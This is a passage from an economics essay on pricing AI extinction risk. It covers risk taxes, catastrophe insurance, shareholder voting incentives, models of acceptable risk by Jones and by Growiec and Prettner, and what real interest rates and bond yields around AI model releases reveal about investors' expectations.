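In Leigh's formula, *S* is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. Wellbeing falls for some years after an ordinary disaster and then recovers, whereas extinction sets every later term in the sum to zero. A share price reflects a similar sum, but of the company's payments rather than the wellbeing of everyone alive.

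Suppose wellbeing stays constant, people discount future wellbeing by 1% a year, and humanity faces a 1% annual risk of extinction. Halving that risk raises total welfare by a third, as much as raising everyone's wellbeing by a third in every future year.

In the lecture, extinction risk depends on dangerous capability and defensive capacity. Policy can slow the growth of the first or speed up that of the second. Leigh wants governments to ask how each new technology affects the chance of extinction, as well as jobs and growth, but he does not propose a specific tax.

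The simplest charge would be a tax equal to extinction risk multiplied by the value of the lives at stake. At $1 million per life, each 1-in-a-million chance of extinction would cost the company $8 billion. The company in the example would then pay for 15 rounds of testing, as in the bottom row of the table, and would owe $2.4 billion in tax on the remaining risk.

The tax would help even if the government's estimate of the risk were inaccurate. If it put the risk at a hundredth of its true level, the company would still pay for eight rounds instead of five. But the tax must fall when the company makes its system safer. A tax on something easier to measure, such as computing power, might persuade companies to build smaller systems but would give them no new reason to test the ones they build.

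*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) discusses several problems with the tax, including measurement. Companies may also pass the tax on to customers, move their work to other countries or give up useful research. Moving abroad is particularly damaging here because the government would lose the revenue while its citizens remained in danger.

Trout has suggested that governments charge premiums for disasters that private insurers will not cover. For extinction, the premium would in effect be a tax, since the government would never have to pay out, and it could spend the money on safety. Other ways of financing catastrophes work differently:

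| Method | Who provides the money, and when | Does the charge rise with extinction risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Tax or government premium | The company, before any accident | Yes, if the government can estimate it |
| Compulsory private insurance | The company pays premiums before any accident, and the insurer pays victims afterwards | Only if survivable accidents become more likely too |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors put up money beforehand and lose it if a specified disaster happens | Hardly at all |
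| Shared liability | Other AI companies pay after an accident that bankrupts the one at fault | No |

Catastrophe bonds could raise more money than insurers have, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), because they draw on financial markets, which have much more capital. But a greater risk of extinction would hardly change the return investors demand, since they would lose everything in an extinction whether or not they had bought the bond. If a company had to post a deposit, refundable if all went well, victims of a survivable accident would be more likely to be paid. But the deposit would not increase shareholders' losses from extinction, since they would lose all the company's assets with or without it.

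Since 1975, American nuclear operators have had a form of shared liability. Each must contribute to the cost of a major accident at any operator's plant, but only after it happens. Trout points out that this did not lead them to police each other. They started to do so after Three Mile Island, when they also began paying premiums in advance.

He therefore favours a narrow insurance requirement for catastrophic risks. Ideally the leading AI companies would jointly own one specialised insurer, which would inspect them all and could pay for safety research that no single company would fund. The law would bar a company from meeting the requirement by insuring itself. The insurer would never receive a claim for extinction, so it would have to charge for that risk separately. Because the companies paying this charge would also own the insurer, a government would probably have to set the amount.

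## Shareholders who would die in the catastrophe

Taxes and lawsuits put pressure on a company from outside. Its own shareholders' fear of extinction does not add to that pressure through the share price. They would die too, but buying or selling a share does not change their chance of dying, so their fear does not affect what they will pay for it.

Voting is different because it can change what the company does. Suppose shareholders must approve a plan that would double a share's value from $100 to $200 if humanity survives, but raise extinction risk from zero to 10%. With the plan, the share is worth $180. Once the company has adopted the plan, an investor will pay up to that amount, however much she dreads the danger. She values the payments the same way when she votes beforehand, but she will oppose the plan because her vote, unlike her purchase, can affect whether she lives.

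The shareholders in Hart and Zingales's model vote against profitable harm out of conscience. When the harm is extinction, even a completely selfish shareholder has a reason to vote for safety.

Share prices leave out lives saved as well as lives lost. If an AI system cures a cancer, patients benefit whether or not they own shares in the company that built it. The share price reflects what the company can charge for the cure, but not the further value patients get from living longer.

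### The shareholder's break-even risk

A woman with $50,000 of shares gains $50,000 if a plan doubles the company's value. If she values a statistical life at $10 million, the gain compensates her for a risk of death of $50,000 ÷ $10 million, or 0.5%. A board that maximizes market value would accept a risk of up to 50% for the same plan.

Her limit depends on how much she owns. With $5,000 of shares, she would accept only a 1-in-2,000 risk, because her gain is a tenth as large but she would lose just as much by dying. If everyone votes selfishly, shareholders should therefore vote more cautiously in companies with many small shareholders than in companies with a few large ones.

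Dividing the gain by $10 million works only for small risks. The next table compares that method with a fuller calculation for someone with $2 million in lifetime resources, including future earnings. In both right-hand columns, she values a life at $10 million when the risk is small.

| Gain if humanity survives | Simple division | Risk aversion of 1 | Risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.5% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
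| $1 million | 10% | 7.5% | 6.3% |
| $10 million | 100% | 26% | 14% |
| $1 billion | 10,000% | 55% | 17% |

The two methods agree for the smallest gain but diverge quickly as the gain grows. At a risk aversion of 2, no amount of money would make her accept more than 17%.

For founders and billionaires, the answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. Suppose the plan would double the value of a founder's $10 billion of shares, and the founder has the same preferences as the woman with $50,000.

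| Risk aversion | Limit for the small shareholder | Limit for the founder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49% | 29% |
| 1 | 0.49% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 0.49% | 1 in 60,000 |

The founder accepts more risk in the first two rows because the founder's wealth doubles, while the small shareholder's rises by only 2.5%. In the last row, a second $10 billion is worth almost nothing to someone who already has the first. This assumes that founders want money to consume. Those who want it to win a race or to pay for a large charitable programme may still have plenty of use for the second.

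Employees who own a lot of shares fall between these cases. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 article in the Harvard Law Review, uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and commercial partners with large claims on a company's future profits. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic weakened ordinary shareholders but left these groups free to push for profit. Under the assumptions above, an employee with $20 million of shares would accept an 8% risk of dying to double the shares' value if their risk aversion is 1, and a 0.7% risk if it is 2.

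Older people have fewer years to lose. A life value of $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left comes to $250,000 a year. If the value falls in proportion to the years remaining, someone with eight years left and $50,000 of shares would accept a 2.5% risk of death. A terminally ill person with one year left and the same shares would accept roughly 20%. If the plan might also produce a cure that gives this person 40 more years, the acceptable risk could be as high as 97.5%, since a 2.5% chance of 40 years is worth one year on average.

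Concern for others lowers these limits. A mother who values each of her two children's lives as much as her own has three lives at stake, so her limit falls from 0.5% to 0.17%.

### How much risk the models allow

Shares are only a small part of what most people could gain from AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, Jones (2023) asks what risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth in living standards. Jones assumes that everyone is identical and that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, a figure that matches American estimates.

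In the simpler of its two models, society chooses how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to further consumption. Society should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, ten being the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

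Suppose the AI carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. At a risk aversion of 1, the value of life rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold with a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, society should never start, because a year of life is already worth more than five years' consumption.

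In Jones's second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk society should accept.

| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
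| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption justifies little more risk than 10% growth does, because people soon have nearly everything money can give them. Longer lives justify much more risk. Halving the death rate would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and in the model the value of extra years does not diminish as the value of extra consumption does.

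Shareholders who consider their own lives when they vote will not always vote for caution. If the woman with $50,000 of shares has 40 years left and expects the plan to give her another ten, she might accept a risk of up to 20%, which is 40 times what her shares alone would justify.

Giving the distant future more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. When Jones does this, the acceptable risk in exchange for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at a risk aversion of 2, because extinction destroys more value. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. This is partly because the model keeps the birth rate fixed, so longer lives mean a larger population, and counts everyone's wellbeing. A selfish shareholder would have no reason to count the extra people.

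### Why another model allows far less

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reaches much lower limits. "P(doom)" is a common name for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. The paper compares a world in which consumption grows by 1.75% a year with one in which AI takes over all important decisions and consumption grows by 30% a year, but the takeover may kill everyone immediately.

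In their main case, with a discount rate of 3% and a risk aversion of 1.5, society should accept an extinction risk of at most 0.28%. The limit is about 45% at a risk aversion of 1, and about 1 in 87,000 at 2. At a risk aversion of 0.7, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. If extinction is certain but delayed, society in the main case should adopt the AI only if people would have at least 196 years first.

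At a risk aversion of 2, Jones's limit is thousands of times higher than Growiec and Prettner's. Most of the gap comes from how the two models value life. Growiec and Prettner measure wellbeing from a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If they used Jones's value of life, the limit in their main case would be about 16% instead of 0.28%.

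That makes 0.28% a poor guide to what people would choose, because nobody behaves as if a year of life were worth more than four centuries of spending. Even so, 16% is far below the 50% a board would accept to double market value, and society gets a much larger gain in exchange.

Growiec and Prettner also find that, at a risk aversion of 1, people should give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is less extreme than it seems, because when consumption grows by 30% a year, losing that much sets people back by only about seven years.

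The economist Danial Lashkari raised a different problem when he discussed Jones's work at a conference (*Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, 2025). Studies find that when income rises by 10%, the value of a statistical life rises by about 5% to 10%. In Jones's framework, that implies a risk aversion of only about 0.3 to 0.8, well below the 2 to 5 that Barro reports from finance.

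The lower figures don't work in Jones's second model, where a risk aversion of 0.8 or less makes growth of 10% a year forever infinitely valuable. Society should then accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds a similar result at a risk aversion of 1 unappealing and prefers higher values. This conflict suggests that a single number cannot describe both how people invest and how they weigh money against danger.

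Lashkari also asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's risk is the same. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. Uncertainty about the probability could lower it too. A shareholder who thinks the risk is between 0.1% and 5% and judges plans by the worst plausible figure will reject a plan she would accept at 0.1%.

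All these limits compare adopting AI now with never adopting it, but shareholders might also vote to wait. At an interest rate of 5%, waiting a year for her $50,000 gain costs the small shareholder about $2,500. Financially, the delay is worth it to her if it cuts extinction risk by more than 1 in 4,000. She would also wait a year longer for any medical benefits, which could matter more to her if she is ill.

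### How much to spend on safety

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks what people should pay to make it safer. The main case has these assumptions:

- There is a 1% risk of extinction, which people face once, after ten years.
- Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- People value a life at $10 million, have a risk aversion of 2 and place no value on future generations.

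Jones concludes that people should spend 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the figure is 8.3% of GDP. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present population, it is 29.5%. In 10 million simulations that Jones ran with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, although it was zero in a third of them.

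These amounts are too large for the assumptions behind them. American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so ten years of spending at 15.8% costs each person about $134,000. But at $10 million per life, removing a third of a percentage point of risk is worth only about $33,000 to each person. The model appears to compare this benefit with one year of spending instead of ten.

If the cost covers all ten years, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero. An initial risk of 5% would justify spending 8.3% of GDP a year, and a risk of 10% would justify 15.8%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Heavy spending could therefore still be right, but only if the risk is much higher than 1%.

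The calculation still shows how little of the benefit share prices reflect. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.67% would add about $170 to the value of a $50,000 shareholding, while the reduced risk of death would be worth about $33,000 to the shareholder.

Lashkari questions whether safety spending is separate from AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how companies build AI. If a company's main safety measure is to develop AI more slowly, people cannot buy that safety elsewhere.

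### Can shareholders repair the harm themselves?

By Friedman's argument, shareholders could donate their gains from a risky AI system, perhaps to independent safety research. That would work if the research made the system as safe as a delay would have, at a lower cost.

But only the company can decide not to release its system, and outsiders may not be able to test a model that it keeps private. No donation can reverse an extinction. Hart and Zingales similarly argue that Walmart shareholders who worry about mass killings might achieve more by ending the company's sales of high-capacity gun magazines than by spending the profits on gun control.

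Shareholders could instead try to punish the company by selling their shares. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares this with voting. In its model, a company can pay a fixed cost to stop polluting, and some investors care about the people it harms. If those investors sell, the price dips and investors who care less buy more shares, which cancels part of the effect. Unless the most caring investors are willing to bear most of the clean-up cost, nobody sells and no company changes.

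Voting works much better in the model. If most shareholders care even slightly about others, they vote for the clean-up whenever it is worth more to society than it costs. An investor with shares in many companies loses very little when one of them becomes less profitable, so a little concern is enough. Broccardo and colleagues assume the harm is spread too widely to affect any one person much, whereas extinction would also give voters a selfish reason to act.

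A single vote among millions will almost never decide the result. Hart and Zingales assume that people vote as if their own vote will decide it, because that is the only case in which it matters. The tiny chance of deciding the vote reduces the expected gain and the expected danger by the same proportion, so it does not change which side a shareholder should prefer. But it gives her little reason to read about AI safety before she votes.

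Takeovers can defeat these preferences. Suppose the shares trade at $100 and a bidder offers $120, intending to run the company in a way that adds a 2% risk of extinction. A woman with 500 shares would gain $10,000 by selling, but at the usual value of a statistical life, a 2% risk of death is equivalent to losing about $200,000. She would therefore vote against the bid. But if there is only a one-in-a-million chance that her 500 shares will decide whether it succeeds, the added risk from selling them is equivalent to losing 20 cents, so she sells, as do others in the same position.

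*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes how this threat can change a company before anyone makes a bid, because directors who want to keep control adopt the profitable policy themselves. A binding vote on the takeover would let shareholders consider the danger as well as the price, but it would not help much at a company like Anthropic, where the founders hold most of the votes on general matters.

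### When funds vote for savers

Many people own shares through index funds and pension funds, which usually vote on their behalf. Like other diversified investors, these funds have more reason to be cautious than the board of one company, but they may count only the financial loss from a catastrophe.

Suppose a woman has $50,000 in a fund that owns the same percentage of every company in the world. Those companies are worth $200 trillion in total, and one of them is an AI company worth $1 trillion, so $250 of her money is in it. If a plan would double the AI company's value and leave the others unchanged, she would gain $250.

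| What the vote takes into account | Highest extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|
| The AI company's shares only | 50% |
| Her whole portfolio | 0.5% |
| Her portfolio and her life | 1 in 40,000 |

A fund manager who votes only for a shareholder's financial interests will accept 200 times as much risk as the shareholder would. She can't correct this by moving to a fund with better returns, because those returns don't account for her death either.

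Some fund managers let savers choose how the fund votes with their shares. Broccardo and colleagues also suggest that funds could attract customers by promising to vote for social goals, so that small shareholders wouldn't have to campaign themselves. Some evidence suggests that shareholders will support such goals. In 2021, 20% of environmental and social proposals at American companies won a majority, up from 3% in 2016. Hart and Zingales note in their 2022 article that shareholders sometimes push for actions that may lower market value. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports a considerable backlash since then, in which many companies have retreated from their social commitments.

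### People who own no shares

Even perfectly informed shareholders could vote to put most of humanity in danger for the benefit of a few. Suppose 20 million people each own $50,000 of a $1 trillion company, and a plan would double its value but carry a 0.4% risk of extinction. Each owner would break even at a risk of about 0.5%, so selfish owners would all vote for the plan.

On average, the plan would kill 80,000 owners and about 32 million other people. At $1 million per life, the others would lose about $32 trillion, while the owners would gain about $1 trillion. The others have no vote, and most of them could not buy enough shares to change the result.

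Very little concern for others would reverse the vote. Each owner gains only about $10,000 from the plan after allowing for the danger to herself. If the owners divide the harm to non-owners equally among themselves, her share is about $1.6 million. She will vote against the plan if she gives that harm more than 0.6% of the weight she gives her own interests. This supports Broccardo and colleagues' view that slight concern can be enough, provided the company holds a vote and tells shareholders about the risk.

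Some people without shares might want the company to take more risk. Jones argues that poor people would be more willing to gamble on AI, because higher living standards would do more for them. But his calculations use the value Americans place on their lives, and at a risk aversion of 2 they imply, absurdly, that life on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death. Much of the world's population lives on less than that, so the model gives no usable estimate of the risk these people would accept.

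## What extinction risk does to saving and interest rates

People save so that they or their families will have something to spend later. Anyone who expects humanity to end within ten years has less reason to save, whether or not they own shares. If enough people expected this, savings would become scarce and borrowers would have to pay higher interest. Extinction risk could therefore raise the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation), even though investors won't pay extra for an asset because it pays out after extinction.

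### The interest-rate rule

A woman who lends a dollar for a year at a real interest rate of *r* makes the same comparison as an investor buying one more share. She gives up a dollar of consumption today for 1 + *r* dollars next year, which she values less if she is impatient, if she may die in an extinction first, or if she expects to be richer by then. The two sides balance when:

1 + *r* = (1 + impatience) × (1 + growth)^(risk aversion) ÷ (1 − extinction risk)

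Growth here means growth in consumption. When all the percentages are small, this is close to a simple sum:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + annual extinction risk + risk aversion × growth

With impatience of 1%, risk aversion of 1 and growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. An extinction risk of 3% a year raises it to 6% (the exact formula gives 6.2%). The price of a safe, inflation-adjusted bond due to pay $100 in 30 years would fall from about $41 to about $17.

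The calculation holds consumption growth fixed, but people who fear extinction can also change how much they consume. Suppose businesses can always earn 3% on new investment, which keeps the interest rate at 3%. With an extinction risk of 3% a year, the rule then gives consumption growth of −1% a year instead of 2%, because people spend more today and run down their wealth. Real economies probably fall somewhere between these cases, so fear of extinction could reduce saving a good deal while moving interest rates only a little.

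### Whether extinction counts like an ordinary death

In the earlier example from Growiec and Prettner, with a 2% annual chance of individual death and a 0.1% annual chance of extinction, a selfish person discounted the future by about 2.1% a year, while a family that replaced members who died discounted it by 0.1%.

Their paper also considers a family that values descendants according to shared genes. A child carries only half of each parent's genes, so births make up for only part of the loss from deaths. If each birth makes up for half a death, the family in the example discounts the future by about 1.1%.

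In all these cases, one more percentage point of annual extinction risk adds one point to the discount rate. The interest-rate rule therefore doesn't depend on how much lenders care about their children. A government that plans for both present and future citizens should likewise discount the future for the risk of extinction, but not for the risk of individual deaths.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who recognise a higher risk of extinction become less patient and therefore less willing to pay for prevention, which makes extinction more likely. They call this the paradox of doom.

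Whether this happens depends on what the prevention does. Suppose wellbeing stays constant and people discount the future by 1% a year for other reasons. The table shows the value of two kinds of prevention in years of present wellbeing.

| Annual extinction risk at the start | Cutting it by 0.1 percentage points | Halving it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 7.6 years | 7.6 years |
| 2% | 1.1 years | 16.7 years |

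The paradox holds for a measure that reduces the risk by a fixed amount, because that reduction is worth less when other dangers are likely to kill everyone anyway. It doesn't hold for a measure that halves the total risk. If most of the danger comes from a single source, such as AI, recognising the danger should make people more willing to pay for prevention.

### Saving and the fear of nuclear war

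The Cold War provides some evidence that people save less when they fear a catastrophe. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, added measures of perceived threat to a standard equation for American saving after the Second World War and found that Americans tended to save less when the threat seemed greater. One measure was the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets closer to midnight when it thinks the danger has grown. Slemrod later compared 19 mostly rich countries in the 1980s and found lower saving where people thought nuclear war more likely, though Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, call this result only suggestive.

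These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of fear on saving. The American study covers decades that also saw recessions and changes in oil prices, inflation and pensions. It measures fear by the Doomsday Clock, which is set by experts whose fears savers may not have shared. The comparison between countries includes only nineteen, too few to allow properly for differences in age, taxes and welfare systems.

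A survey of individuals avoids some of these problems. For *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod interviewed Americans by telephone in April and October 1990, as the Cold War was ending. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving, and they planned to save less relative to their current saving. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. But gloomy or impulsive people might both fear war and save little, and a telephone interview may not measure those traits well.

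By Barro's reasoning, people who expected to survive a nuclear war but be poor afterward should have saved more. The lower saving therefore suggests that people were thinking mainly of their own deaths, or expected the war to destroy their savings.

Studies of ordinary mortality give clearer evidence of cause and effect. When a new AIDS treatment reached different parts of Malawi at different times, people who could expect to live longer saved more and spent more on education. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Chow and colleagues consider such studies the best available evidence that extinction risk would reduce saving. If anything, extinction should have a stronger effect than ordinary death, because a dying parent can still save for her children. But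 none of these studies measures interest rates, and Chow and colleagues found essentially no research on how extinction risk affects them.

### Why safe and fatal AI would both raise rates

Chow and colleagues nonetheless proposed using interest rates to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They consider two outcomes: safe AI that raises economic growth to 30% a year or more, and fatal AI that kills everyone.

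People have little reason to save if they expect to be dead or very rich. If impatience is 1% and risk aversion is 1, growth that is certain to be 30% a year implies a real interest rate of 31%. Real rates never exceeded 5% in the data Chow and colleagues collected.

Their January 2023 post also allows for uncertainty about when transformative AI arrives and whether it is safe. In the model, consumption grows by 1.8% a year until the AI arrives. There is then an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% and a 15% chance that everybody dies. Without any prospect of such AI, the model gives a 30-year real interest rate of 2.8%. The table shows how much different forecasts add to that rate.

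| Chance that transformative AI arrives | Percentage points added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors put very little probability on transformative AI within ten years, and not much on it within 30 to 50 years. If these investors were wrong, anyone who knew better could make a great deal of money by betting that rates would rise.

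In the model, interest rates show almost nothing about whether investors expect rapid growth or extinction. Raising the chance that the AI is fatal from zero to 100% moves the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. After ten years of 30% growth, people would consume about 14 times as much as before, so at a risk aversion of 1, another dollar would be worth about a fourteenth of what it is worth today. After extinction it would be worth nothing, which makes little difference to somebody deciding whether to lend today.

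The same problem arises at lower rates. A real rate of 6% could reflect a 3% annual extinction risk with 2% growth, or no extinction risk with 5% growth, so a high rate alone is not enough to tell extinction risk from fast growth.

Business investment might help to distinguish an expected boom from expected extinction, because only the boom would give a company reason to build data centres. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on investment in 2025, and forecasters expected them to spend roughly twice as much in 2026. Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Investing despite that risk suggests that the firms expect rapid growth. It does not show that they consider the technology safe, because a company that maximizes market value may build for the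 boom even if it sees a substantial chance of disaster.

### How closely rates follow growth

Chow and colleagues tested the growth part of their argument by comparing real interest rates with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years. They measured real rates directly from the yields, or annual returns, on government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, after subtracting an allowance for the risk of government default.

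The real interest rate was about 0.6 percentage points higher where forecasters expected GDP to grow one percentage point faster a year. In a larger sample, where Chow and colleagues had to estimate real rates by subtracting inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields, the difference was only 0.19 points. When they looked at how rates and growth forecasts changed together over time, the estimates ranged from about 0.2 to 1 point.

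Expected growth is only loosely related to real rates, explaining at most 27% of the differences in them and only 1% in the larger sample. Other studies, many of which used short-term rates or estimated inflation differently, found a weak or negative relationship. Chow and colleagues planned to use patent news to test whether expected growth causes higher rates, but had not finished that test in the 2023 paper. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version still finds that real rates rise with both expected and actual growth.

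Even the lowest estimate implies that a jump in growth from 2% to 30% would raise the real interest rate by more than five percentage points. But no country's expected growth has ever been near 30% in the data, so this extrapolates far beyond the evidence.

### What a low rate can rule out

On 31 March 2026, the American 30-year real rate was 2.75%. Halperin, on Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), called this the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He said it did not suggest that investors expected growth of 10% or 30% a year soon. Growth of 5%, which he would consider astounding, would be hard to detect.

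Extinction risk would be hard to detect in real interest rates too. A risk of 1% a year adds one percentage point to the rate, even though it amounts to a 26% chance over 30 years that everyone dies. The 30-year real rate rose by two points in 2022 alone, which Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

Their model also predicts a rate of 2.8% without AI, but the actual rate was 1.6%. This 1.2-point gap is as large as the effect of a 30% chance of extinction within 30 years. They reply that the change in the rate matters more than its level. They attribute the gap to other influences, such as people saving for emergencies, but those influences can also change.

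Some writers have drawn stronger conclusions than the method allows. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) describes a one-year real rate of 1.2% as "utterly at odds" with the development of human-level AI within 20 years. A one-year rate reflects expectations for only that year, so it is little help in dating an event that may be 15 years away. The paper also gives the 30-year rate, 1.6%, which is more relevant but has the problems described above.

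Even a long-term rate reflects only what lenders believe, and few investors may believe that AI could kill everyone. Chow and colleagues suggest thinking of prices roughly as averages of investors' views, weighted by wealth. If people with 1% of the world's wealth expect an extinction risk of 3% a year, and everybody else expects none, the average risk is 0.03% a year, which would add only 0.03 percentage points to the interest rate. The believers could have more influence if they bet heavily, and Chow and colleagues think investors would be unlikely to pass up a trillion-dollar opportunity. But a low rate could then reflect the believers' reluctance to bet as well as a low risk of extinction.

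Government borrowing can raise interest rates for reasons unrelated to AI, and AI companies now borrow heavily too. Halperin cites a Meta bond of about $27 billion and thinks borrowing to build data centres is probably already pushing rates up. Chow and colleagues expect a transformative boom to outweigh all such influences. That answers the objection when the predicted rate is 31%, but not when the question is whether extinction risk has added one percentage point.

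### When fear makes people save more

Workers who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save, even if they also fear extinction. Suppose a worker with a risk aversion of 2 sees a 1% chance each year that her consumption will halve. If it did, a dollar would be worth four times as much to her, so this risk raises the average value of a dollar next year by 3%. That is enough to cancel the effect of a 3% annual extinction risk on her saving.

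Greater uncertainty about growth also lowers interest rates. At a risk aversion of 2, one more percentage point of expected growth raises the interest rate by two points. But if the standard deviation of growth also rises from 2 to 10 percentage points, the rule in Chow and colleagues' paper subtracts about 1.9 points, leaving the rate almost unchanged.

Chow and colleagues accept that unequal gains would weaken AI's effect on interest rates. But they argue that the people who become rich would have the most influence on prices, and that an economy could not grow by 30% a year without benefiting most people. The second argument is doubtful if machines do nearly all the work and a small group owns them.

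The economist Caleb Maresca has reached opposite conclusions about interest rates with two different models. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that people who are wealthier when AI arrives will control more of the AI labour that replaces human workers. Competition for wealth beforehand raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. In the second model, which Blockworks describes, the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. AI shifts wealth towards owners of risky assets, while people who depend on wages have more reason to want safe ones.

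Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that the kind of growth matters too. If AI keeps inventing things that people badly want, such as treatments that add years of healthy life, another dollar may remain valuable to them however rich they become, so they would still have reason to save. Chow and colleagues agree that new goods could keep interest rates down during a boom. New goods would not prevent extinction risk from raising rates.

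### Bond yields around AI model releases

Andrews and Farboodi looked for the effect of AI on the market for US government bonds in a 2025 paper originally called *Pricing Transformative AI*. In a version from later that year, they found that long-term yields fell around model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. Chow and colleagues' argument suggests that yields should rise if a release makes transformative AI seem closer.

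The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Average yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks later. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because some outsiders had tried the model early.

To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates with the same number in each year. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and allowing for the many bonds they tested, a result this extreme would arise by chance about 4% of the time. A test with weaker assumptions about how companies time their releases gives 8%. With windows of 30 trading days, the figures are 13% and 15%.

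Andrews and Farboodi then used Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts, to separate encouraging releases from disappointing ones. Near 17 of the 30 dates, the typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier. Yields fell clearly around those dates and changed little around the other 13. Neither the share price of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, nor the American stock market as a whole showed this pattern.

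The interest-rate rule gives two simple explanations. If risk aversion is 2, the average release either lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the annual chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because the rule multiplies growth by risk aversion.

Added up over 30 releases, either expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, or the annual chance of extinction or abundance would have fallen by 2.93 points. Both are hard to believe. The second implies that investors in late 2022 put the annual chance at 2.93% or higher. At 2.93% a year, the chance over 30 years is 59%, which doesn't fit with the low real rates of the time. Long-term real rates also rose between the end of 2022 and March 2026, so other forces must have outweighed any effect of the releases.

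Andrews and Farboodi have another reason to doubt that extinction risk explains everything. A change in extinction risk alone would not affect the price of ordinary government bonds relative to inflation-linked ones, but that relative price did move around the releases, at least for long-maturity bonds.

Other explanations do not require investors to become gloomier about growth. Workers may buy safe bonds because they fear losing their jobs, as in Maresca's second model. AI may enrich people who save much of what they gain. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest that good news about AI makes US government debt look safer, since faster growth would raise tax revenue. But Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against a US government default.

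Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined the same question for open models, which anyone can download and run. Yields rose around releases of open models and fell around releases of closed ones. This would make sense if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, though the number of releases is small.

Investors therefore seem to react to AI news, but the evidence does not show whether they expect AI progress to make extinction more likely. If faster progress raised their estimate of that risk, the effect on yields was too small to outweigh whatever pushed yields down.

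### Bets paid in advance

Chow and colleagues advised people who think transformative AI is near to bet on higher interest rates. One way is to borrow long-term government bonds, sell them, and buy them back for less if rates rise. Suppose a bond makes a single payment in 20 years. If its real yield rises from 1.6% to 4.6%, its price falls by about 44%, and the seller keeps the difference after costs. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has written publicly about making a bet of this kind.

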